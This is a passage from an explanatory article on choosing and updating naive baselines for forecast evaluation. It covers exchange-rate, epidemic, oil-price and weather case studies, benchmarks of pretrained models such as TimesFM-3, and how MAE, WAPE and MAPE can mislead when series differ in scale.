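Persistence also has an advantage when the level of a series shifts. Suppose a series has $\varphi$ = 0.5, $\sigma$ = 10 and a mean of 100, and the mean jumps to 120. A model fitted before the jump still forecasts a return halfway to 100, so its forecasts are now about 10 too low on average. Its one-step MSE rises from 100 to 200, while that of persistence is 133 both before the jump and soon after it. Refitting on an expanding window corrects the model slowly, because the many old observations outweigh the few new ones. *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability* (2014) contrasts persistence with the average of all past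 values, and finds that persistence has the advantage after a change of regime because it responds quickly. However, persistence also follows every temporary spike.

### Why plots make a trailing forecast look good

People often present a forecasting model by plotting its one-step forecasts over the actual values. For persistence, the forecast line is the actual line moved one step to the right. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that this looks convincing because the eye judges the horizontal distance between the lines, which is one step, while the error is the vertical distance. When a series climbs by 10 a day, the two lines run close together even though every forecast is 10 too low.

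Statistics that measure the fit to the level of a series create the same illusion. For a first-order autoregression with $\varphi$ = 0.95, one-step persistence has an MSE of 0.1$V$, so an analyst could truthfully report that it "explains" 90 percent of the variance. With $\varphi$ = 0.99 the figure is 98 percent. Persistence gives no information in either case about whether the next value will be higher or lower.

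Hewamalage and colleagues suggest a scatter plot of actual values against forecasts, which removes the time axis and the misleading horizontal gap. If the series wanders over a wide range, however, even this plot will show a tight diagonal. A stricter method is to plot changes instead of levels by subtracting the last value from both the forecast and the outcome. Persistence then appears as a column of points at zero, and a model with no skill appears as a shapeless cloud. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues calculated the correlation between forecast and actual changes for their fixed half-life model. It averaged 0.04 one month ahead and 0.53 five years ahead, which shows the model's skill more clearly than an overlay of two lines.

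Persistence forecasts from a single origin form a flat line. Real series fluctuate, so users often conclude that the software has failed. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the flat line may be the best forecast. A forecast that minimises squared error is an average over all the paths the series might take, and that average is smoother than any one path. Adding realistic fluctuations would make the forecast look more like the real series but increase its expected squared error.

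### Forty years of exchange-rate forecasts

The best-known case of fitted models failing to beat persistence is in economics. *Empirical exchange rate models of the seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) compared several models on the dollar's rate against the pound, the German mark and the yen, and on a trade-weighted average of the dollar's rates. The random walk, which forecasts that the rate will stay at its last value, did as well as any estimated model from one to twelve months ahead.

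Some of the models explained exchange rates through economic quantities such as money supplies, interest rates and trade balances. A real forecaster would have had to predict those quantities first, but Meese and Rogoff gave the models the values that actually occurred. This deliberate leakage favoured the models, which makes their failure to beat the last value more striking. Meese and Rogoff's follow-up, *Was it Real?*, found that the dollar models did "somewhat less badly" in a later period.

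Economists have been trying to overturn the result ever since. Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, reviewed the attempts and repeated many of them on newer data. She concluded that "it depends" whether exchange rates are predictable. The more successful models were linear, estimated few parameters, and used either a country's net foreign assets or the variables central banks consider when setting interest rates. Success was usually limited to some countries and short periods, and no model beat the random walk across all countries and periods. Several predictors fitted past exchange rates well but failed to forecast new ones. Rossi also cautions that the random walk's strong performance does not prove that currency markets are efficient.

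Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, pooled 8,413 results from this literature, each the ratio of a model's RMSE to that of the random walk. The mean ratio was 1.042, so the average published model had an RMSE about 4 percent higher than the random walk, which has nothing to fit. The standard deviation was 0.231, so many individual models could still have beaten the random walk, some because they were better and others by luck.

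They then estimated how the ratio varied with the features of each study. The effects below are approximate and hold the other features constant.

| Feature of the study | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|
| Model based on purchasing power parity, compared with one based on money supplies | 7% lower |
| Nonlinear model, compared with a linear one | 5% higher |
| Structural model, compared with a linear one | 6% higher |
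| Data from many countries used together | 3% lower |
| Each additional year of horizon | 2% lower |
| Publication in a top-ranked journal | 3% lower |

Purchasing power parity is the theory that exchange rates eventually offset differences in price levels. It implies a slow return to a mean, and for models of this form the autoregressive calculation predicts small gains at first and larger ones later. Linear models and data from many countries both reduce the noise in the parameters, so their advantages are consistent with the estimation-error explanation. Jackson and Magkonis include an article by Ca' Zorzi and colleagues in their data, so the two pieces of evidence are not fully independent.

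Jackson and Magkonis treat the last row as a sign of publication bias, since good results may be easier to publish in leading journals. But leading journals may also attract better models. If there is bias, the true average ratio is probably worse than 1.042.

### Epidemic forecasts made in real time

Nearly all exchange-rate studies are backtests, designed by people who already knew the history they were testing on. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which worked with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), avoided that problem by collecting forecasts every week before the outcomes occurred. Universities, companies and individuals submitted predictions of deaths, cases and hospital admissions.

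*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes the baseline that the hub added. Its central forecast was the latest weekly count at every forecast horizon, and its ranges came from the size of past weekly changes. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, which uses the same kind of baseline for West Nile virus, explains that the past changes are made symmetric, so that a rise and a fall of the same size count equally and the centre stays at the last value.

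Evaluators scored the ranges with the weighted interval score, a generalisation of the absolute error that penalises a range for being wide and for missing the outcome. Lower scores are better. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, applied the score to 79 weeks of death forecasts from 28 models, including the baseline. Of the other 27 models, 18 beat the baseline, three of them by only 1 or 2 percent. The best was the hub's ensemble, which combined the submitted forecasts and scored 39 percent lower than the baseline.

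The effect of lead time was consistent with the autoregressive calculation. One week ahead, 11 models had a lower average score than the baseline, and four weeks ahead, 19 did. Every model was less accurate at four weeks than at one, but the baseline's errors grew faster.

Case forecasts did much worse than death forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 22 teams' models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did for the country as a whole. These counts support the paper's discussion section, which reports that only a few case forecasts beat the baseline, rather than its abstract, which reports that most did. One reason case forecasts did worse is that deaths follow cases by some weeks, so death forecasters could use reported cases as an early signal. Case forecasters had no equally clear signal.

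Persistence beat most teams even while cases were rising or falling quickly, when a forecast of no change should have done badly. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to its wide ranges. The teams usually predicted a smaller rise or fall than occurred, and their ranges were so narrow that the outcome often lay outside them. The baseline missed the direction of change, but its ranges better reflected the uncertainty. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, during the early Omicron wave, when the ensemble's errors reached their highest level.

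In *SpatialEpiBench*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) backtested 11 forecasting methods on 11 epidemic data sets, using rolling origins. The methods all use data from neighbouring regions. Most did worse than repeating the last observed value when forecasting one day to one month ahead, even in periods that an algorithm had marked as outbreaks. Lyu and colleagues found that the models missed or underestimated outbreaks, handled zeros and outliers poorly, and gained little from knowing which regions border each other.

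The short training histories probably explain part of the result. Lyu and colleagues retrained every model from scratch at every eighth step on the latest 100 observations, and held out a fifth of those to choose between versions. That is a realistic amount of data for a new epidemic but very little for a neural network, so estimation error would have been large. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about how these methods perform with short histories, but weaker evidence about how much information from neighbouring regions could add with longer ones.

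### Where persistence is weak

For a series that returns to its mean, persistence gets steadily worse as the horizon grows. Once $\varphi^h$ is close to zero, the last value contains almost no information about the outcome, and the MSE of persistence is nearly twice that of forecasting the long-run mean. For a random walk, the errors also grow with the horizon, but no other forecast does better.

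Persistence is easy to beat even one step ahead when a series varies randomly around a stable mean. Suppose weekly sales vary independently around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A forecast of 50 has an expected squared error of 100, while persistence has 200 because its error combines the noise in the last week with the noise in the next one. The average of the last ten weeks, which doesn't require knowing the true mean, has an expected squared error of 110, so estimating the mean adds much less error than repeating the last value.

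*Model-free quantification of time-series predictability* calls persistence a particularly bad choice for series that change significantly at every step. In the earlier example, where demand alternates between 10 and 12, persistence is wrong by 2 every time, twice the flat forecast's error.

A single bad reading can also cause large errors. When a state reported a backlog of old COVID-19 deaths in one week, the hub's baseline repeated the inflated count for the following weeks. Cramer and colleagues found that such outliers accounted for many of the baseline's largest errors, while most other models did not show unusual errors after them. Simple exponential smoothing is a natural compromise for a noisy series whose level moves slowly.

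The loss from a steady trend depends on how large the trend is next to the random changes. If a series rises by $c$ per step on average, with random changes of variance $\sigma^2$ around that rise, persistence has an expected squared error of

$$h\sigma^2 + h^2c^2$$

The second term is the error from ignoring the trend. When $c$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, a forecaster who knew the trend could cut the MSE by 1 percent at lead 1, 11 percent at lead 12 and 50 percent at lead 100. Estimating the trend as the average of $R$ past changes instead adds $h^2\sigma^2/R$, so at every lead it lowers the MSE only if $R$ is greater than $(\sigma/c)^2$, which is 100 in this case. This may be why Rossi found the random walk without a trend to be the hardest benchmark to beat in exchange-rate forecasting, since the average monthly drift of a major currency is small compared with its monthly fluctuations. For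 a company whose sales grow by a similar amount every month, a few observations are enough.

Strong seasonality hurts persistence even more, because values half a cycle apart tend to lie on opposite sides of the mean. If a series follows a regular wave, persistence half a cycle ahead has four times the MSE of always forecasting the mean. A model that beats persistence at that horizon may have learned only the seasonal pattern, which the seasonal naive forecast uses without any fitting.

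## Which naive forecast to compare a model with

Persistence repeats the last observed value, but a forecaster may have more than one last value to choose from. Economists usually study oil prices as monthly averages, so the last value is the average for the month just ended. At the end of the month they also know the price on its last trading day, which is more recent.

Studies of the real price of oil (the price adjusted for inflation) long used the monthly average as the no-change forecast, and many reported models that beat it. *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil* (Baumeister and Kilian, 2011) reported mean squared errors (MSEs) up to 25 percent lower one month ahead. Their later paper, *Forecasting the Real Price of Oil in a Changing World*, combined the forecasts of several models and reported MSE reductions of up to 18 percent, with gains at every horizon up to two years.

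In *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020) based the no-change forecast on the closing price on the month's last trading day instead of the monthly average. If daily prices follow a random walk, this change alone cuts its MSE by about 46 percent one month ahead, more than either of those reported gains.

### The two errors in a 21-day month

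Suppose oil climbs steadily from \$70 to \$80 during March. The March average is \$75, so the conventional no-change forecast for April's average is also \$75. But if daily prices are a random walk, the best forecast for every day in April, and therefore for April's average, is the last March price, \$80.

To find the expected squared errors, let each daily change have variance $\sigma^2$ and each month have 21 trading days. The first change in April affects all 21 of April's prices, so it enters the average in full. The second affects 20 of them and enters with weight 20/21, and so on down to 1/21 for the last. The changes are uncorrelated, so the closing-price forecast has an expected squared error of

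$$\frac{21^2 + 20^2 + \dots + 1^2}{21^2}\,\sigma^2 = \frac{3311}{441}\,\sigma^2 \approx 7.5\,\sigma^2$$

The monthly-average forecast has this error too, plus the error from starting at the wrong price. March's last daily change affects only one of March's 21 prices, so the average misses 20/21 of it. It misses 19/21 of the change before that, and so on. This adds

$$\frac{20^2 + 19^2 + \dots + 1^2}{21^2}\,\sigma^2 = \frac{2870}{441}\,\sigma^2 \approx 6.5\,\sigma^2$$

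The total is 14.0 daily variances, compared with 7.5 for the closing price, a ratio of 0.54. Each further month ahead adds 21 daily variances to both errors, so the closing price keeps the same absolute advantage, but its relative advantage shrinks as the ratio rises to 0.88 at three months, 0.97 at a year and 0.99 at two years.

Averaging also creates a pattern that a model can learn. A jump in the price in the middle of March raises March's average above February's, and it raises April's average above March's because it affects every day in April. Working showed in 1960 that successive changes in such averages are correlated even when the underlying changes are not. For 21-day months the correlation is 0.25. A model given only monthly averages can use this correlation to beat the monthly-average forecast by up to about 7 percent in MSE, although nobody could make money by predicting the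 daily price.

The last closing price is a good baseline because daily oil prices behave roughly like a random walk. If each day's value also contained separate noise that lasted only that day, the last value would carry all of that noise into the forecast, while the 21-day average would carry only a twenty-first of its variance. The average would become the better baseline once the noise variance exceeded about $6.8\,\sigma^2$. A small shop's daily takings may well be that noisy, in which case its last day of trading would be a poor basis for forecasting next month's total.

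If a forecaster has only monthly averages, the latest average is the last available value, and a model that beats it is useful. But beating it doesn't show that the underlying daily series is predictable.

### Published oil models against the closing price

Benmoussa and colleagues tested the argument on West Texas Intermediate, a US benchmark crude, using only the data available at each origin from 1992 to 2018. The table gives each MSE divided by that of the monthly-average forecast, so lower is better and 1 means no gain. The Bayesian VAR predicts the oil price jointly with oil production, economic activity and inventories, and restrains its many parameters to reduce estimation error. Futures prices are the prices traders agree on today for buying or selling oil at a later date.

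| Months ahead | Closing price, in theory | Closing price, in the data | Bayesian VAR fitted to averages | Bayesian VAR fitted to closing prices | Futures, from closing prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.80 |

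The closing price performed almost exactly as the random-walk calculation predicts. The Bayesian VAR fitted to averages beat the conventional baseline by 3 percent one month ahead, but its MSE was 59 percent higher than that of the closing price. Four simpler models, which used only past oil prices, beat the conventional baseline by 5 to 8 percent at one month. The correlation that averaging introduces could by itself account for gains of that size.

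Fitting the models to closing prices lowered most of their ratios to between 0.57 and 0.62 one month ahead, but none was significantly better than the closing price's 0.61. Only the futures-based forecast significantly beat the closing price, and only at 12 and 24 months, where its MSE was about 12 and 19 percent lower. That result depends on the period. Benmoussa and colleagues note that Alquist and Kilian (2010), using data from before 2010, did not find that futures beat the last closing price.

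Later re-evaluations of published models reached similar conclusions:

- Ellwanger and Snudden (2023), in *Forecasts of the real price of oil revisited*, found that one month ahead, every existing forecast that had beaten the monthly average did worse than the end-of-month price.
- Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden (2025), in *A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, replicated Baumeister and Kilian's work and found no consistently significant gain over the end-of-month price at short horizons. Futures-based forecasts did consistently better, but only at longer ones.
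- Ellwanger and Snudden (2025), in *Putting VAR forecasts of the real price of crude oil to the test*, found no significant advantage for newer VAR models at horizons under one year. The monthly-average baseline had distorted the Diebold-Mariano test at horizons of up to 18 months.

Ellwanger and Snudden worked on all of these studies, so the studies do not confirm the result independently. The derivation is easy to check, however, and forecast combinations show the same weakness when the target changes. They beat the no-change forecast for monthly averages at every horizon up to 24 months, but at almost all horizons they have no significant advantage for end-of-month prices.

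*Carpe diem* (Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden, 2026) showed for the first time that models using information from daily prices can beat the end-of-month closing price at short horizons. In some cases these models almost halved the forecast error compared with existing models. Their gain over the closing price is probably much smaller, since moving from the average to the closing price already removes nearly half of the MSE in theory.

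Some researchers still use the monthly average. *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (2026) compares forecasts of the range of possible oil prices with this baseline, and reports significant gains at short horizons that fade at longer ones. Averaging alone would produce the same pattern, so a comparison with the closing price is needed to tell how much of the advantage is real.

### Seasonal naive, drift and historical mean

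Other series call for a different naive forecast altogether. If a season has $m$ periods, the seasonal naive forecast is

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_{t+h-m\lceil h/m \rceil}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. This is the latest observed value from the same point in the cycle. With monthly data and a horizon of 18, the forecasts for leads 13 to 18 repeat those for leads 1 to 6. A program that simply looks back 12 months from lead 13 would use the actual value at lead 1, which lies after the origin, and the baseline would look too strong.

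The historical mean is the average of all values up to the origin:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} y_i$$

The drift forecast, used earlier on the eight-value series, extends the average past change.

| Naive forecast | Series that call for it | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The level wanders with no clear pattern, as with exchange rates | Noise around a stable level, strong trends or seasons |
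| Seasonal naive | The same cycle returns each day, week or year, as with electricity demand | A trend, because the forecast is a whole cycle out of date |
| Drift | The level rises or falls by a similar amount at each step | A trend that stops or reverses |
| Historical mean | Values vary around a stable level, as with sales of some spare parts | Shifts in level |

The best naive forecast can change with the lead. For a stationary series with variance $V$, persistence has an expected squared error of $2V(1-\rho_h)$, where $\rho_h$ is the correlation between values $h$ steps apart. Seasonal naive has an expected squared error of $2V(1-\rho_m)$ at every lead up to the seasonal period $m$. Suppose hourly electricity demand has a correlation of 0.95 at one hour, 0.5 at six hours and 0.9 at 24 hours. Persistence then has half the MSE of seasonal naive one hour ahead (0.1$V$ against 0.2$V$), but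 five times its MSE six hours ahead ($V$ against 0.2$V$).

Seasonal naive also copies last season's noise. If monthly sales vary independently around a fixed yearly pattern with noise variance $\tau^2$, its expected squared error is $2\tau^2$. Forecasting with the average of the same month over the last five years reduces this to $1.2\tau^2$. But if sales rise by five a month, seasonal naive is 60 too low on average, and the five-year average is 180 too low. The M4 forecasting competition used a baseline called Naive2, which removes the seasonal pattern where a test finds one, repeats the last adjusted value and puts the pattern back. It responds to recent changes in level while keeping the seasonal pattern.

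Ebrahim and colleagues found that these baselines performed very differently on simulated series. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), a method's MAE divided by that of a naive forecast on the data used for fitting. On a growth curve that levels off, persistence had a MASE up to 5.65 times that of the best method. On a process whose seasonal pattern slowly changes, seasonal naive beat Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3 at every series length, with MASEs of 1.01 to 1.05 against 1.12 to 1.32.

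Seasonal naive did so well partly because Ebrahim and colleagues set its season length to 12 periods. In another version of the simulations, with only 24 observations per series, they instead chose the season length with an automatic rule, which treated such short series as non-seasonal. The baseline's MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26, and TimesFM-3, whose MASE stayed at 1.45, went from losing to the baseline to being the best method. An analyst who knows that the data are monthly should use that fact to set the baseline's season length.

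On slow-selling items, which had a 30 percent chance of a sale in each period, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22 to 26 percent lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method. But forecasting zero for every period gave an even lower MASE, because the median was zero. On a squared-error measure, the historical mean beat TimesFM-3's standard forecast at every length. Without these two comparisons, the pretrained model would have appeared to have learned something about irregular demand.

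The safest approach is to calculate several naive forecasts and choose the main one using data from before the test. Picking the baseline with the lowest test error sets a harsher standard, because that error may be low partly by luck. Picking the weakest baseline is an easy way to make a model look good.

### Persistence and climatology in weather forecasting

Meteorologists compare their forecasts with both persistence and climatology, the average for the date over many past years (often 30 years). If it is 30°C today and the long-run average for tomorrow's date is 24°C, the persistence forecast for tomorrow is 30°C and the climatology forecast is 24°C. Today's departure from the average is a good guide to tomorrow's weather but a poor guide to the weather the week after next.

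The table compares the forecasts using the earlier autoregression, assuming that, on average, 80 percent of any departure from the date's average remains a day later. It gives expected squared errors as multiples of $V$, which is now the variance of the departures. The blend is the date's average plus the share of today's departure that is expected to remain.

| Days ahead | Persistence | Climatology | Blend of the two |
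|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A weather model with an MSE 25 percent below that of persistence five days ahead would have an MSE of about 1.01, slightly worse than the 1.00 from climatology. A model with half the MSE of climatology one day ahead would have an MSE of 0.50 and do worse than persistence. Comparing each model with both references would reveal these failures.

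Beating both persistence and climatology is still a fairly weak test when their errors are nearly equal. When the correlation with today's departure is one half, each has an error of $V$, while the blend has 0.75$V$. A model could therefore beat both by 25 percent without using any information about fronts or pressure systems. The blend requires estimating the correlation, but estimating one parameter from decades of daily data adds little error.

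Climatology must also use only years before the forecast origin. Where the climate is warming, an average of the previous 30 years will usually be too cool, so an average of more recent years may be harder to beat. Historical averages are also useful baselines outside meteorology, such as the average demand for each hour of the week.

### Updating the baseline at every origin

The persistence forecast should be updated whenever the origin moves. Analysts sometimes repeat the last training value through the whole test period while giving the model each new observation. This is an easy mistake to make because a forecasting program may fit the naive method once and return the same value for every test date, while a machine-learning model's input table contains the actual previous value for each date.

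The table compares frozen and updated persistence with a simple model that averages the last three observations. Each makes one-step forecasts of the last four values in the eight-value series.

| Observation | Actual | Persistence, frozen | Persistence, updated | Average of last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| 7 | 16 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| 8 | 18 | 13 | 16 | 15 |
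| MAE | | 2.75 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

The three-value average has an MAE 18 percent lower than frozen persistence but 29 percent higher than updated persistence. An analyst who froze the baseline would wrongly report an improvement.

The distortion grows with the length of the test. For a random walk, the frozen forecast has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$ on the first test date, $2\sigma^2$ on the second and $N\sigma^2$ on the last of $N$, so its average is

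$$\frac{N+1}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

Updated persistence has an MSE of $\sigma^2$ every month. Over 24 months, the frozen baseline's MSE is 12.5 times as high. A model with five times the MSE of updated persistence would therefore still have an MSE 60 percent lower than the frozen baseline's.

The monthly-average oil forecast had a milder form of the same handicap, because the researchers already had the daily prices from which they calculated the averages. The models can be handicapped instead, as in the Elche pseudocode, where persistence used a value one day newer than the models received.

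A model sometimes has information that a naive forecast cannot use, such as a calendar of planned promotions. Using the calendar is fair if it exists at the origin, but a win over persistence then reflects the value of both the calendar and the model. Also comparing the model with a simple regression on the same calendar helps separate the two.

### TimesFM-3 on monthly series

Besides the simulations, Ebrahim and colleagues ran a rolling-origin backtest on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. They used up to three origins per series, 12 months apart, with an 18-month horizon. TimesFM-3 had a mean MASE of 0.914, compared with 1.280 for the seasonal naive forecast, and was more accurate on 80 percent of the series.

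Much older methods did about as well as TimesFM-3. Automatic ARIMA, which chooses and fits a classical autoregressive model for each series, had a mean MASE of 0.923, and an equal-weight combination of three classical methods had 0.907. Neither differed significantly from TimesFM-3. The 29 percent gain over seasonal naive is therefore weak evidence for the value of pretraining, because automatic ARIMA gained 28 percent. Contamination could also have helped TimesFM-3, since the M4 data have long been public and could have been in its training data.

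For the official M4 test period, the latest of the three origins, Ebrahim and colleagues also included Naive2. FFORMA, the M4 runner-up, uses the features of each series to learn how to weight several forecasts. Theta is a classical method that won the earlier M3 competition.

| Method | Mean MASE | Reduction from seasonal naive (1.306) | Reduction from Naive2 (1.092) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | 0.889 | 32% | 19% |
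| TimesFM-3 | 0.929 | 29% | 15% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.939 | 28% | 14% |
| Theta | 1.006 | 23% | 8% |

Changing the baseline cuts TimesFM-3's apparent gain by about half and Theta's by about two thirds, but doesn't change how the methods rank. Either baseline therefore works for choosing among the four methods, but Naive2 is the one to use when deciding whether any of them is worth running.

TimesFM-3 had a clearer advantage with short histories. When every method used only the last 24 months, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.046, 20 percent below seasonal naive, while automatic ARIMA had a MASE of 1.175, only 10 percent below. With two yearly cycles, a classical program has little data for estimating a seasonal pattern.

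TimesFM-3 could lose badly to persistence over long horizons. Ebrahim and colleagues extended the forecast horizon for the simulated growth curve to 48 steps and used 200 observations of history, so the series had already levelled off near 200 when the forecasts began. TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 by the last step. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for automatic ARIMA and 1.11 for persistence.

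TimesFM-3 significantly beat only seasonal naive on the 101 economic series from after its documented training data. Seasonal naive is a weak baseline for interest rates and similar series, which wander and have little seasonality, because it repeats values that are up to a year old.

### Nine industrial data sources

In *IND-Eval*, Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark of 187 forecasting tasks from nine public sources, including oil wells, a microgrid and a metro train. They ran the pretrained models Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 on it themselves. TiRex-2 is a recent model that can forecast several related series together. The table gives each model's MASE divided by that of seasonal naive, so a value below 1 means the model did better than it.

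| Source | Persistence | Seasonal naive | Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3W (oil wells) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.756 |
| NEATS (offshore drilling) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.915 | 0.899 | 0.924 |
| PRONTO (multiphase flow) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.754 | 0.957 | 0.617 |
| Mesa del Sol (microgrid) | 1.280 | 1.000 | 0.864 | 0.901 | 0.841 |
| Tablet compression | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.729 |
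| MetroPT-3 (metro train) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.409 | 0.394 | 0.354 |
| ETT (transformers) | 1.280 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.836 |
| Electricity (meters) | 2.050 | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.723 | 0.699 |
| Solar (simulated plants) | 1.740 | 1.000 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 0.869 |
| All nine, equally weighted | 1.217 | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.779 | 0.713 |

Every model beat both naive forecasts on every source, though TiRex-2 improved on them by only 4 percent on PRONTO. The two baselines are identical for five sources because Haugland and colleagues found no fixed cycle to repeat there. They used a seasonal period only where a real cycle applied across the task, fitted within the models' input history and was visible in the data. One day of the microgrid's ten-second readings has 8,640 values, more than the models' limit of 4,096, so the baseline for those readings was also persistence.

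The choice of baseline matters most for electricity and solar power. TimesFM-3's error on the electricity meters was 66 percent lower than persistence's but only 30 percent lower than seasonal naive's. For solar power, the reductions were 50 and 13 percent. Most of the apparent gain over persistence on the solar data therefore comes from predicting the daily cycle of sunlight.

For daily electricity totals, Haugland and colleagues used a seasonal naive forecast with a period of one, as in an existing benchmark, so it repeats the previous day's total. Many buildings use less power at weekends, so repeating the total from the same day of the previous week would probably have been harder to beat.

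The large gains at some of the other sources also call for caution. On PRONTO, the models received the future settings of three controls, which persistence cannot use, and the source contains only six events. On 3W and MetroPT-3, Haugland and colleagues removed some windows in which the readings hardly changed, judging this from the values to be forecast as well as the history. Persistence does best on nearly flat windows, so removing them makes it easier to beat.

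The comparison also omits the historical mean. If values at the origin and the target date are uncorrelated and normally distributed, forecasting the mean gives an MAE 29 percent below that of persistence. TimesFM-3's gain was 27 percent on tablet compression and 24 percent on 3W, so in principle the mean could have done as well on both. Under the same assumptions, it would not have matched the 65 percent gain on MetroPT-3.

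## How MAE and SMAPE mislead across series of different scale

Most backtests cover many series, so ranking the methods requires combining errors from all of them. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, call MAE natural for a single series but unsuitable for comparing accuracy across several, because its size depends on the scale of the data.

### Screws and drills

Suppose a wholesaler sells about 10,000 screws and 10 drills a week. The table gives the MAE of two models and of persistence on each product.

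| Method | MAE, screws | MAE, drills | Average MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 200 | 5 | 102.5 |
| Model 2 | 210 | 1 | 105.5 |
| Persistence | 250 | 2 | 126.0 |

Model 1 has the lowest average, 19 percent below persistence, but its drill forecasts are much worse than repeating last week's sales. Model 2 beats persistence on both products but has a higher average than model 1, because its screw forecasts miss by ten more screws a week. Those ten screws are 0.1 percent of weekly screw sales. Model 1's drill forecasts miss by four more drills than model 2's, which is 40 percent of weekly drill sales.

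The ranking also depends on the units. If the wholesaler counts screws in boxes of 1,000, the MAEs for screws become 0.20, 0.21 and 0.25, and the averages become 2.6 for model 1, 0.6 for model 2 and 1.1 for persistence. Model 1 falls from first place to last, although no forecast has changed. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that converting sales from one currency to another changes scale-dependent measures in the same way. The mix of products matters too. With screws counted singly and three products like drills instead of one, model 2 would have the lowest average MAE, at 53.25 against 53.75 for model 1.

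Squaring the errors gives large series even more weight. Screws make up 98 percent of model 1's total absolute error. If every error were as large as the average for its product, screws would make up 99.9 percent of the model's total squared error.

The first M-competition, held in 1982, compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, recount that Zellner declared a Bayesian method the most accurate in the contest because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield then re-examined the data and showed that just five of the series dominated the RMSE ranking.

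Armstrong and Collopy also measured how unstable such rankings are. They drew five groups of 18 annual series and five groups of about 20 quarterly series from the same competition, ranked 11 to 13 methods within each group, and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between groups was 0.20 for RMSE and 0.50 for MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error. They estimated that an RMSE ranking needs 170 annual series to reach the statistical significance that a MAPE ranking reaches with 49. They did not test MAE, which also depends on scale but doesn't square the errors.

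### When a pooled MAE is right

Pooled MAE is the right measure when a one-unit error costs the same in every series. If the wholesaler paid a fixed fee for each item over- or under-ordered, model 1 would be cheaper, with a total error of 205 items a week against 211 for model 2. Hewamalage and colleagues add that a business may reasonably care most about its largest series, and that MAE and RMSE are the best options when all the series have similar scales.

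According to *Revisiting Day-ahead Electricity Price* (2024), risks, profits and costs in most electricity trading depend linearly on the price and on the forecast error. For the same quantity of power, an error of 5 euros costs about as much when the price is 20 euros as when it is 200, so an analyst can average the errors of cheap and expensive hours without rescaling them.

When the cost per unit differs between series, the analyst can convert errors into money before averaging. If an error costs one cent per screw and \$20 per drill, model 1's errors cost \$102 a week, persistence's \$42.50 and model 2's \$22.10. Armstrong and Collopy make a similar point about stock control, where losses depend on money tied up in extra stock or lost in missed sales, not on percentage errors. However, companies often don't know the cost of an error, and researchers who test methods on thousands of unrelated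 series have no common cost to use.

A percentage can hide the same dominance by large series. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) divides the total absolute error by total sales:

$$\text{WAPE} = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum |y - \hat{y}|}{\sum |y|}$$

When WAPE is computed over all products together, every method's total error is divided by the same number, so WAPE ranks the methods exactly as pooled MAE does. Averaging a separate percentage for each product can give a different ranking.

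| Method | Screws | Drills | Average of the two | Both products pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0% | 50% | 26.0% | 2.05% |
| Model 2 | 2.1% | 10% | 6.1% | 2.11% |
| Persistence | 2.5% | 20% | 11.3% | 2.52% |

*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, calls for both an average across series and a pooled figure, because the average describes a typical series and the pooled figure describes the error relative to total volume. If analysts report only "WAPE" without saying how they combined the series, readers can't tell which figure it is.

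Averaging percentage errors has the opposite weakness. Suppose a third model has an MAE of 1,000 on screws and 0.5 on drills. Its percentage errors are 10 and 5, so its average of 7.5 percent beats persistence's 11.3 percent, even though its screw forecasts are four times as far off. The drill series has too much influence on the average, at least for anyone buying the screws.

### Why MAPE rewards low forecasts

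MAPE divides each absolute error by the actual value for the same date:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{|y_i|}$$

*A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling* describes it as the most widely used measure for putting series on an equal scale, because of its simplicity. Managers understand a 10 percent error without knowing the units.

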